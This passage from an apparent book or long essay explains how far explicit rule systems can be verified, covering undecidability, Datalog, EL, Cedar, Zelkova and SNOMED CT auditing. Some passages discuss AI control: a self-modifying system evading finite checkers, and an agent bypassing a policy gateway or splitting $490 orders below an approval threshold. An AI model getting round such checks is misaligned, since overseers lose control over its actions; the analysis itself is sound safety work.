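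Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can certify one fixed finite system, but objects that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct for arbitrary safety conditions, but it leaves individual conditions open, just as Conway's theorem leaves the Collatz conjecture open. For example, if no rule assigns a route by rail, no parcel will go by rail, however many airports the depot serves. Melo and colleagues proposed to certify systems that they had designed for the purpose, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't rule out.

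Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed finite system can be intractable in the worst case, but notes that this doesn't make every specification intractable.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

His other main argument is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't stay fixed. By AGI he means a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. He represents self-modification as a procedure that takes a program and returns its next version. He assumes that the silent program counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after an update, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. He then applies Rice's theorem to the property "an update does not change whether this program is safe". This property is semantic and non-trivial, so no procedure can determine for every program whether the program has it.

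This theorem is correct, but he draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can certify a system's continued safety unless the system has stopped changing what it computes. A counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a program quotes every customer a delivery fee of $20, and each night an update raises all its quotes by $1. A program counts as safe if it quotes every customer a fee and never quotes $13. The update makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always quotes $12, and it has no effect on the silent program, so all his assumptions hold. Yet the program that starts at $20 will quote $21, then $22, and so on, so it's easy to prove that it will never quote $13 even though its output changes every night.

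Another gap in his argument is that his conclusion is about systems that somebody has already certified, while the undecidability in his own example comes entirely from programs whose current safety is unknown. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so someone who knows that the current version is safe can predict the effect of the update without analyzing the program.

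Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that developers can avoid his theorem by permitting only certain kinds of update, though this somewhat limits self-improvement. For example, the depot could let its system add rules for new addresses every night but forbid it to remove the final check for batteries on planes. The manager's condition would then still hold after every update.

He also argues that a system can evade any practical check. For any checker that observes behavior on a finite set of inputs, he constructs a series of programs that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But he extends the argument to every checker that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that no procedure can inspect infinitely many inputs one by one. A checker that reads the rules doesn't have to inspect inputs one by one, just as the text search for "rail"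 covers every parcel the depot could receive without routing any of them. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same assumption when he argues that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, since he treats any weaker supervisor as seeing only part of the system's behavior.

### From no general method to unpredictable AI

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make the broader argument, based on the work of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behavior, and that powerful enough AI models will therefore be unpredictable. If a system can run any program, no procedure can predict what it will do for every program and input. But a laptop can also run any program, within the limits of its memory, and an accountant can still be sure that her spreadsheet will add up a column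 of figures correctly. Whether an AI system's ordinary work is more like the spreadsheet or more like Contrary depends on its design and its tasks, which these theorems don't address.

Großmann is more careful with the same results, despite the title of his paper. He describes them as worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. In his view, they count only against a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended conditions. His wider claim that alignment is not solvable also relies on arguments about monitoring, training and rare failures, which need separate evidence. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The designers of a symbolic system can often choose those restrictions before they write any rules.

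## Finite systems and restricted rule languages

The proofs of undecidability assume that a program can use as much memory as it needs. Real computers have a fixed amount, so strictly speaking, undecidability never affects an actual machine. A deterministic machine with finitely many states must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Running it for as many steps as it has states is therefore enough to find out whether it stops.

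The number of states usually makes this impossible in practice. Suppose a system records whether each of ten employees at the depot may read, edit or delete each of ten files. That takes 300 true-or-false facts, such as "Ann may read the payroll", which have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, a problem that engineers call state explosion.

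### Little memory, a lot of time

A very simple rule can take a system through all its states. Suppose someone operates a row of 300 lights, all off at the start, by repeating one instruction: find the first light that is off, turn it on, and turn off every light before it. She only has to remember which lights are on. Each step adds one to the binary number the lights represent, so they are all on only after 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps, far more than she could complete in her lifetime.

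PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast general method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

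Propositional planning is an example. A list of true-or-false facts describes the world, and each action has conditions and changes some of the facts. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that determining whether any sequence of actions leads to a given goal is PSPACE-complete. A planner can't always answer by writing out a plan, since the plan for the lights has 2³⁰⁰ − 1 actions. But it can look for a halfway point, a combination of facts that it can reach in half the steps and from which it can reach the goal in the other half, and then check each half the same way. With 300 facts, the planner has to store at most one combination for each of 300 levels of halving, which takes about 11 kilobytes. Trying all the halfway points would take even longer than listing every state.

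A similar result holds for linear temporal logic, the language that Greenman and colleagues tested on students and researchers. Model checking determines whether every run of a finite system satisfies a formula. Großmann cites a 1985 proof by Sistla and Clarke that model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete. The standard method takes time proportional to the number of states times a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Engineers mostly write short formulas, so the number of states tends to be the bigger obstacle.

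Like the undecidability theorems, these results are about general methods and don't show that a particular system is hard to check. Even the row of lights is easy to predict once someone notices that it counts in binary. Writing a million in binary shows which lights will be on after a million steps.

Some restrictions make a whole class of systems easy to analyze. Suppose actions can only make facts true, and their conditions can only require facts to be true. Then no action can interfere with another, so the planner can apply every action whose conditions are met, in any order, until nothing changes. With 300 facts, at most 300 actions will make a new fact true.

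### Three languages and what they leave out

The designer of a symbolic system can build such restrictions into the rule language. How much more predictable the system becomes depends on what she gives up.

First-order logic places few limits on what rules can express. It combines "every" and "some" with "and", "or" and "not", so the depot could write "every parcel is in some container, and no container holds both a battery and a solvent". Alonzo Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every set of first-order statements, whether a given conclusion follows from them. A systematic prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may otherwise search forever. Some conditions still can't be expressed in first-order logic. A formula about flights can express that one airport is within two flights of another, or within ten, but no formula can express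 that it is reachable when the number of flights has no fixed limit.

Datalog can say this with two rules:

1. If there is a flight from X to Y, then Y is reachable from X.
2. If Y is reachable from X and there is a flight from Y to Z, then Z is reachable from X.

Datalog consists of if-then rules like these. In its basic form, it has no "or", no "not", and no way to introduce things that the facts don't mention, so it can't say that every parcel is in some unnamed container. These restrictions ensure that the rules always terminate and are confluent. With 61 airports, there are only 61², or 3,721, possible statements about what is reachable from where, and the engine stops when it can add no more. For a fixed set of rules, the running time grows as a power of the number of facts. It can grow exponentially with the size of the rules, because a rule that mentions ten airports could match the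 61 airports in about 7 × 10¹⁷ ways.

It is much easier to know what a Datalog program does with one set of facts than with every possible set. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar* that it is undecidable whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. If the depot's manager tidies up her rules, she can run the old and new versions on today's flights and compare the answers, but no procedure can always determine whether the two versions would agree on every possible set of flights.

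EL belongs to a family of languages called description logics, which define classes of things. In EL, the depot could state that any parcel containing some battery is hazardous and that every lithium battery is a battery. The engine would conclude that any parcel containing some lithium battery is hazardous. EL has "and" and "some" but no "or", "not" or "only", so the depot could not use it to define a safe parcel as one that contains no batteries, or as one that contains only books.

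Unlike Datalog, EL can refer to things that no fact mentions, as in "every manager reports to some manager". An engine that invented a new manager each time it applied this statement would never stop. An EL engine instead uses one typical member for each class, so the typical manager reports to the typical manager. With 1,000 classes, there are at most a million statements of the form "every A is a B", and another million for each relation such as "reports to". Reasoning time therefore grows only as a power of the size of the knowledge base. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 300,000 classes, uses such a language. Adding either "or" or "only" to EL would make the worst-case time exponential.

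### Rights that leak

Access control shows how small the difference can be between rules a computer can check and rules it can't. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents the rights in a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might have rights to. If certain rights are present, a command makes a fixed series of changes. It can add or remove rights, and create or destroy users and files. It has no loops or branches, and it can't test whether a right is absent.

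One of their commands creates a file and makes its creator the owner. Another lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. If Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe execute one and read the other, the table looks like this:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A right leaks if a command can add it to a cell that doesn't already contain it. Owners are supposed to be able to share files, so Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted users from the table before asking about leaks. For example, Sam owns Data and wants to know whether Joe could pass on the right to read it. With Sam removed, nobody owns Data, and only an owner can give out rights to it, so Joe could not.

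Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every set of commands and every starting table. They showed that the table can work as a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into cells, and its instructions depend on the symbol it is reading and on its current state. In the proof, each cell of the tape is a user who owns the next cell. A user's rights to itself show which symbol the cell contains and, if the machine is there, which state it is in. One instruction might be "in state q, if the cell contains X, write Y, move left and switch to state p". The corresponding command is short:

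If A owns B, and B has the rights q and X to itself, then remove both rights, give B the right Y to itself, and give A the right p to itself.

When the Turing machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state, so a procedure for detecting leaks would solve the halting problem. The proof also yields a fixed set of commands for which no procedure can detect leaks from every starting table.

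The size limits of real systems make the question decidable, but not easy. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is PSPACE-complete when no command can create users or files, as in the example with ten employees and ten files. If commands can create users or files but can't remove anything, the question is still undecidable, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes. If commands can do neither, the earlier argument about actions that only make facts true applies.

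| Commands can create users or files | Commands can remove things | Whether a right can leak |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | undecidable |
| yes | no | undecidable |
| no | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| no | no | decidable; at most one useful step per right and cell |

The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change. But such a command can't both create a file and make somebody its owner, and Harrison and colleagues considered the restriction too severe for interesting systems. They argued that checking systems restricted this way is NP-complete. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof, which several popular textbooks had reproduced. The mistake was to assume that commands that remove rights make no difference. Under the 1976 definition, however, a right also leaks if one command removes it from a cell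 and another puts it back, because it was missing just before the second command. This consequence apparently escaped specialists for decades, even though the definition is only a few lines long. Tripunitara and Li gave a new proof of the original claim.

According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder also presented a specific system whose security a computer can decide in linear time. In their take-grant system, a person with the take right over somebody can copy any right that person has. A person with the grant right over somebody or something can give that person or thing any right she has. Anyone can create a new object and have both rights over it.

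Suppose Ann has the take right over Ben, and only Ann can read the payroll. Rights seem able to move only from Ben to Ann. But if they cooperate, Ben can get access to the payroll too:

1. Ben creates a folder, which gives him the take and grant rights over it.
2. Ann takes the grant right over the folder from Ben.
3. Ann grants the folder the right to read the payroll.
4. Ben takes that right from the folder.

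A take or grant link therefore allows rights to travel both ways. If everybody in the system can act, a person can obtain a right exactly when a chain of these links, in either direction, connects her to somebody who has it. A computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the network. Take-grant commands create new objects, like those in the undecidable systems, but every take-grant system uses the same few commands, so mathematicians only had to work out their consequences once.

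Harrison and colleagues compared their problem to one in programming language design. No procedure can determine for every grammar whether some text has two readings, but a test can certify a large class of grammars as unambiguous, and most programming languages have grammars in that class. Harrison and colleagues thought an equally useful class of protection systems would be very difficult to find.

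### Cedar

Cedar is an authorization language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed for automatic analysis. A Cedar policy permits or forbids certain people or programs to perform certain actions on certain resources, and may add conditions. The engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The order of the policies does not affect the decision, and the language has no loops.

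In an example by Cutler and colleagues, one policy in a to-do list application lets all users create lists and view the ones they own, and a second forbids interns from creating any. Somebody then replaces both with a single policy that makes an exception for interns. Cedar's analysis translates the old and new versions into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for a request on which they differ. It finds one, because the new version also stops interns from viewing their own lists. In tests on three sample applications, such comparisons took an average of 75 milliseconds. There is no general procedure for making them in Datalog.

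Groups in Cedar can belong to other groups, but never in a circle. Cutler and colleagues' translation states this condition only for the limited number of people, groups and resources that a given set of policies refers to, and they proved that this is enough to make the analysis sound and complete. The obvious alternative, stating the condition for every group, made the problem undecidable and caused timeouts and "unknown" answers.

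In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) used the proof program Lean to check that five such analyses were sound and complete, though she still had to trust the solver. The proofs revealed subtle bugs in the translation. When she ran a demonstration tool on sample applications, the solver took less than 40 milliseconds per question, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of eight sets of policies. This speed comes from the restrictions on the language, and the running times are far from the worst cases implied by PSPACE-completeness.

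However, Cedar's analysis doesn't answer the question about leaks. A policy's decision depends on current data about groups and ownership, which the application can change. For example, a user may add the interns to the readers of her list. The analysis can prove that no intern can create a list, whatever the rest of the data, but it can't determine whether somebody will remove a particular intern from the group, after which the ban would no longer cover him.

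### A weak layer around a strong reasoner

None of these weaker languages can do everything a general reasoner can. A Cedar policy can reject a route that puts a battery on a plane, but it can't find a route. EL can classify parcels but can't express "if the flight is canceled, send it by ship or wait". A designer who wants both power and predictability can put a general reasoner inside a system and use a weaker language to check the system's output.

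*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) proposes building this separation into the programming language. A program can compute anything, but it has no instructions for sending an email, changing a file or otherwise affecting the world. It can only produce an "intent", a finite description of an action it proposes. A separate interpreter checks the intent against the policies and records its decision, then carries out the action, refuses it or waits for outside approval. Like the judge in Melo and colleagues' proposal, the interpreter checks a piece of data rather than the program that produced it, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the check.

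McCann concedes that deciding decidable questions about finite data is trivial. He says his new contribution is a language that offers no other way to act, and he reports 454 computer-checked theorems about the model and its properties. The theorems don't show that anyone will write good policies. McCann works for the company that develops the system. He also suggests replaying last week's intents under a new policy to find out what would have happened. The replay shows which of those intents the new policy would have refused, but not what would have followed, because a program that receives a refusal may try something else, and the old records don't contain that next attempt.

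AWS has sold a similar arrangement for AI agents since March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks each against Cedar policies. Two AWS scientists argue in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that nobody can predict what the language model inside an agent will decide, so engineers should treat the model as untrusted and control its access to tools.

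They also claim that auditors without technical training can understand Cedar policies, but one of their examples suggests that understanding a policy isn't always enough to see what an edit will do. The policy permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The extra condition looks like a restriction, but the new policy permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy would have denied. Cedar's analysis detects the change automatically.

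If a policy forbids refunds above $500, a manager can know that the agent won't issue one through the gateway. But the agent might still issue one with a tool it can reach without the gateway.

Checking requests one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several requests. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the threshold for approval. If the threshold is $500, 20 orders of $490 will spend $9,800 without anybody's approval. AWS has since introduced Dogwood, a language for policies about sequences of actions. Because these policies depend on past actions, analyzing them can involve the long series of steps that make planning and leaks hard to check. But some are still easy to analyze. If the gateway keeps a running total and refuses any order that would take it above $5,000, nobody has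 to consider the possible sequences of orders to know that the agent will stay within its budget.

Other harms don't appear in the request in a form that a policy can recognize. A policy can restrict whom the agent emails, but a weak language has no good way to express that the message must not mislead the customer. The layer also depends on receiving accurate information. In the AWS example, the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model fills in the number of items and the type of product. If the depot's planner reports whether a parcel contains a battery, a policy against batteries on planes will let through any battery that the planner fails to report. The manager would have to get that information from somewhere else, such as a scanner at the loading dock.

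## What explicit rules let an auditor check

If the depot's manager is worried about batteries on planes, she can check that alone, without predicting every route her system will assign. Explicit rules are most useful for this kind of targeted audit, which checks one stated property or consequence of a knowledge base. An auditing program can work on the same statements that the inference engine will use. If it reaches an answer, the answer can cover every parcel the depot could receive, including ones nobody would have thought to test, and the program can often list the rules behind it. By contrast, people in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged specifications by reading them and were right less than half the time.

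### Five audits of the depot

The depot's original five rules illustrate the main kinds of audit. Rules 3 and 4 assign the routes. A parcel that must cross water and has no route yet goes by air if it is urgent, or by ship if it is hazardous.

| Audit | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a statement follows | Must a parcel for an island cross water? | Yes, by rule 2 |
| Find the smallest set of rules that produces an unwanted conclusion | Which rules put an urgent battery for an island on a plane? | Rules 2 and 3 |
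| Scan for contradictions, gaps and redundant rules | Which parcels get no route? | All that stay on the mainland, and all others that are neither urgent nor hazardous |
| Prove that the system never reaches a forbidden state | Can the forward engine give a parcel a second route? | No, because rules 3 and 4 both require that it has none |
| Remove a rule and run the engine again | What happens to the urgent battery without rule 3? | It goes by ship, and the customer gets a warning |

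The gap in the third row is easy to miss because a rule is missing and nothing is wrong with the five that exist. The fourth answer holds for all parcels, and the manager can get it before any arrive. A machine can always answer such questions if the rule language is restricted enough, but it will sometimes fail to answer them in a more expressive language.

### Why a finger counted as an arm

SNOMED CT contains more than 350,000 statements, far too many for anyone to audit by reading. The statements define medical classes in a version of the restricted language EL, and an engine uses them to work out which classes are kinds of which others. *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL* reported that the statements implied that amputation of a finger was a kind of amputation of an arm. Anyone who used SNOMED CT to search hospital records for arm amputations would also have found patients who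 had lost only a finger.

It turned out to be a workaround for a weakness of EL. Basic EL can't express the rule that a part of a part is also part of the whole, which is needed to infer that a finger is part of the arm because it is part of the hand. But it can infer that every A is a C if every A is a B and every B is a C. SNOMED CT therefore represented a body part by three classes. For the hand, these were the entire hand, the hand part (anything that belongs to the hand but isn't all of it) and the hand structure, which covers both. "The finger is part of the hand" then became "every finger structure is a hand part".

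This works well for injuries. An injury to the hand can be anywhere in it, so the definition refers to the hand structure, and the engine correctly concludes that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. Amputation of the hand removes all of it, so its definition should have referred to the entire hand, but it referred to the structure. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, reproduce the mistake in a simplified knowledge base of 12 statements. Four of them are responsible:

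1. An amputation of the finger is an amputation located in a finger structure.
2. An amputation of the hand is an amputation located in a hand structure.
3. Every finger structure is a hand part.
4. Every hand part is a hand structure.

Statements 3 and 4 imply that anything located in a finger structure is also located in a hand structure. Under statement 2, an amputation located in a hand structure is an amputation of the hand. By the same reasoning, it is also an amputation of the arm. A doctor who read the four statements one at a time could easily approve them all.

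### Finding the responsible statements

The four statements form a minimal set because the conclusion follows from all four together but not from any three of them. Researchers call the search for such sets axiom pinpointing. The simplest method removes statements from the knowledge base one at a time. If the unwanted conclusion still follows, the statement stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. The statements that remain at the end form a minimal set.

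This takes far too long on a large knowledge base because every statement needs its own test. A faster method tests half the knowledge base at once and, if the conclusion still follows from that half, discards the other. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn improved on this by first collecting the statements that could matter. Their program starts from the name "amputation of finger", adds any statement whose conditions mention only names it has already reached, adds the new names in that statement, and repeats until nothing changes. They proved that this collection contains every minimal set for the conclusion, so the program can ignore everything else.

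They tried all three methods on the January 2005 release, which had 379,704 statements, using an ordinary PC of the time:

| Method | Time to find a minimal set |
|---|---|
| Remove statements one at a time | unfinished after 24 hours |
| Discard half at a time | 26 minutes |
| Collect the 57 relevant statements, then discard half at a time | about half a second |

The minimal set had six statements, because SNOMED CT's real definitions were more complicated than the simplified ones. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn also tested 27,477 other conclusions. The program took about a second per conclusion on average, and 78% of the minimal sets it found had ten statements or fewer, while the largest had 36. This is an impressive result for explicit rules, because a person can easily read ten statements but could never read the whole knowledge base.

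She still has to decide which of the statements to change. Statements 3 and 4 also support the correct conclusion about injuries, so deleting either would remove that conclusion along with the error. The program can't determine which conclusion is wrong, since both follow in the same way. There may also be several minimal sets, as there were for nearly a third of the conclusions in the test, and a repair has to change or delete at least one statement in each. Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn describe a chain of inferences in which each link has two alternative supports, so a chain of 20 links has more than a million minimal sets.

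Someone also has to notice the unwanted conclusion. More than five million such classifications followed from the 2005 release. A doctor who judged one every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about 870 working days to review them all. The engine can at least compute them all before a hospital uses the vocabulary, but if a system acts as soon as it reaches a conclusion, an explanation may come too late to help, as Wiener warned.

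### Repairing SNOMED CT

*How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, by Baader, Schulz and colleagues, discusses two ways to prevent the error. SNOMED CT's authors can keep the three classes and define amputations by the entire body part, but this works only if they choose the right class every time. They could instead use a more expressive relative of EL that can state the general rule about parts and still allows fast reasoning. It would use two relations. "Has location" would pass from a part to the whole, so a finger injury is also a hand injury, but "has exact location" would not, so a finger amputation is not also a hand amputation.

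The second solution makes the extra classes unnecessary, and it sped up classification in earlier experiments. But hospitals and other users might still refer to the old classes, and a fully compatible version needed an additional rule that OWL 2, the standard language for such vocabularies, doesn't permit.

SNOMED CT didn't switch at once. Seyed, Rector and colleagues found in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT* that it still used the three classes and had not yet applied them to every body part. Kent Spackman, who worked for the organization that maintained SNOMED CT, told them in 2011 that a variant of the more expressive approach was under consideration. SNOMED CT's logic can now state the general rule about parts, but its anatomy still distinguishes a hand structure from an entire hand, and authors still have to pick the right one.

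### Scanning a rule base for anomalies

Pinpointing starts from a conclusion that somebody already suspects, while other programs look for suspicious patterns anywhere in a rule base. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* dates the first of these programs to 1982, when researchers at Stanford wrote a checker for ONCOCIN, a medical system. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) presented CHECK, which could suggest missing rules and chart the dependencies between rules.

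*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes four kinds of anomaly. A rule is redundant if removing it would never change a result. Rules conflict if acceptable inputs can lead to incompatible conclusions. Rules are circular if a chain of inferences can return to its starting point. A gap is an acceptable input for which the system should reach a conclusion but doesn't.

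KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Labs, finds conflicts by working out which minimal combinations of inputs lead to each conclusion. In the depot, "island and urgent" leads to air, and "island and battery" leads to ship. A parcel can have all three features, so the program would report a possible conflict without anyone having to think of such a parcel. (It ignores the engine's policy for choosing between rules, which is what settles the matter in the depot.)

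Each input in a combination can be required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Real rule bases produce far fewer. KB-Reducer generated 35,000 combinations when it checked one with 570 rules, which took 10 hours of processor time. Boeing used a later version on seven of its systems and found a variety of faults, though the program's developers considered it very computationally demanding. According to Preece, KB-Reducer's original test for redundant rules was incorrect because the result depended on the order in which the program processed the rules.

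Preece and Rajjan Shinghal ran a similar checker, COVER, on four systems that other people had built for practical use. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, gives the number of anomalies of each kind, which add up as follows:

| System | Task | Rules and other objects | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | diagnosing faults in an astronaut's jetpack | 170 | 10 |
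| TAPES | recommending adhesive tape | 230 | 25 |
| DISPLAN | planning health care | 405 | 66 |
| DMS1 | diagnosing faults for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 17 |

The developers had already tested these systems and delivered them to users. One rule in the jetpack system could never fire, because it required the automatic attitude control to be off while its gyroscope was on. The author had typed "off" instead of "on". A conflict in DISPLAN was less obvious, because each of the two rules involved makes sense alone. One rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home, and the other marked every question about a patient's home as irrelevant if the patient was homeless. "Going home" was on the list of such questions, so it received two incompatible values, "no" and "irrelevant".

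But an anomaly isn't always an error. In the Bell Canada system, COVER reported a rule as redundant because a more general rule covered the same cases. The designers had deliberately listed the specific rule first, knowing that the engine would use whichever came first, but COVER had no information about that policy.

### How many faults the checkers find

COVER's counts show that checkers find real errors, but not how many they miss. To measure that, researchers deliberately put faults into a system and count how many are found. Preece reviewed several such studies. In one, developers and subject experts examined two systems from the nuclear power industry. Groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups that used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59% of the faults.

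Researchers at the University of Savoie tried three tools on altered versions of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. Together the tools found at least 61% of the errors in each version, with little overlap between tools. In a third study, a basic checker did much worse than people who designed test cases by hand, but that system had only 41 rules and the testers could try every possible input. Preece considered the evidence sparse and the studies hard to combine.

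A clean report from such a checker is therefore weak evidence that a rule base is correct. The tools compare statements only with each other, not with facts about the world. A checker can detect without further information that a system might classify a patient as both male and not male, but it will flag a patient who is male and pregnant only if somebody has declared the two incompatible.

### Zelkova and cloud access

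In the early 1990s, researchers could prove that a rule-based system would never reach a forbidden state only for small examples such as tic-tac-toe, and even then with great effort. AWS now answers questions of this kind many millions of times a day. Its customers write policies that determine who may do what with their data. As in Cedar, a single denial overrides any permission. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a program that translates these policies into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*.

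The paper on Zelkova gives the example of two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Suppose formula X is true of exactly the requests the first policy permits, and formula Y is true of exactly those the second permits. Zelkova can use the solver to look for a request that makes X true and Y false. None exists, so the second policy permits everything the first does. If Zelkova instead looks for a request that makes Y true and X false, the solver can return a stranger's request to read the answers, which the second policy permits because its exception mentions only students. An administrator focused on preventing cheating could easily miss this.

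The problem is PSPACE-complete because policies can contain wildcards that stand for any text, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in less than 160 milliseconds. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, the solver cvc5 handles about a billion calls a day across the company's policy checks and other tools. If the solvers time out while checking a customer's storage, AWS treats the storage as public and can block access to it. This is cautious, but it means an unstable solver can lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing.

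*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk whose speakers built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. A plain text search for "everybody" would indeed have flagged the course folder. But it would also flag a policy with a second statement that denies access to all strangers, and the customer would have to work out by hand whether the two statements together were safe.

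### Who chooses the question

A post on the AWS Security Blog promised customers that with Zelkova "you no longer need to think about what questions to ask about your policies". This is partly true. Few customers will write a formal specification, so AWS built a service that lists who outside an account can access its resources. The customer only has to say whether each entry is intentional.

But the check still depends on a question, which AWS's engineers have chosen for the customer. A list of outsiders with access won't show that the wrong employee can read the payroll. Even "public" needs a definition. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of Zelkova's criteria is whether a policy allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy that admits strangers from slightly fewer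 addresses than that threshold will pass that part of the test.

An auditor also can't always combine correct answers about individual policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role named Ace that belongs to one account and tries to read photos stored in another. Ace and the photo store can each have a policy.

| The photo store's policy | Ace's policy | Decision |
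|---|---|---|
| allows Ace's account | none | denied |
| none | allows Ace to read the photos | denied |
| allows Ace's account | allows Ace to read the photos | allowed |

When Zelkova examines each policy separately, it finds in both the second and third rows that the store's policy doesn't grant access to Ace and Ace's own policy does. Yet the decisions differ, so no formula that uses only those two answers can be right in both cases. Such a formula leaves out that the store trusts Ace's account, whose administrator has passed the permission on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues built a new analyzer that represents this delegation explicitly. When they tested it against the real authorization engine and its documentation, they found unusual cases that led AWS to correct the documentation.

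An audit of policies is only as accurate as its model of the engine that applies them. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) describes how AWS spent four years building a new version of its authorization engine and used formal verification to make sure it behaved like the old one. The engine makes a billion decisions per second, so even a very rare discrepancy would soon affect somebody.

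### Proofs that a machine checks and nobody reads

The manager also has to trust the auditing program. SMT solvers are large and complicated, and a bug could make one report that a dangerous policy is safe. One remedy is for the solver to output a proof, which a much smaller program then checks. The checker only has to confirm that each step is valid, not find the proof, so a careful programmer can review its code or prove it correct.

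Suppose a solver has three statements: the parcel is late or lost, a late parcel earns a refund, and a lost parcel earns a refund. Its proof contains the step "the customer gets a refund". To test this step, the checker assumes there is no refund. Then the parcel can't be late or lost, which contradicts the first statement, so the checker accepts the step. Every conclusion is forced, so the checker never guesses or searches. To prove that a set of conditions is impossible, the solver supplies a list of such steps that ends in a plain contradiction.

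Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method in 2016 for a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They asked whether one could color every whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to color that many numbers, so the solver had to eliminate huge groups at a time. The solver took two days on 800 processors. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

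Anyone can learn to check a step of this proof, but reading all 200 terabytes at 2,000 characters a minute without a break would take about 190,000 years, so no one has read the whole thing. A machine has verified every step, and mathematicians have excellent grounds for believing the result, but the proof gives them little idea of why no valid coloring exists from 7,825 on.

Checking also adds work. In Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar solves century-old problem with automated reasoning*, Heule says it would be a clear win if the proof-checking phase added 10% to the work instead of 150%.

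AI systems now write long proofs for Lean, a proof-checking program. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had produced about 25,000 lines of Lean for a proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. Readers who trust Lean can skip almost all of those lines, but they still need to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. For example, if the depot manager's rules define "by air" as "by plane", a proof that no battery goes "by air" doesn't cover helicopters.

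Lean can't be trusted unconditionally either, as Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. Everything else in Lean relies on its core program, so a flaw there is more serious than a flaw in a solver. But the core is small, which makes it easier to repair.

### AI models as auditors

All these audits require someone to think of the question first. Language models may help, because they can read thousands of lines of code or rules and point to places that look wrong. Most of the evidence so far is about security flaws in ordinary software, which is also explicit text that follows exact rules.

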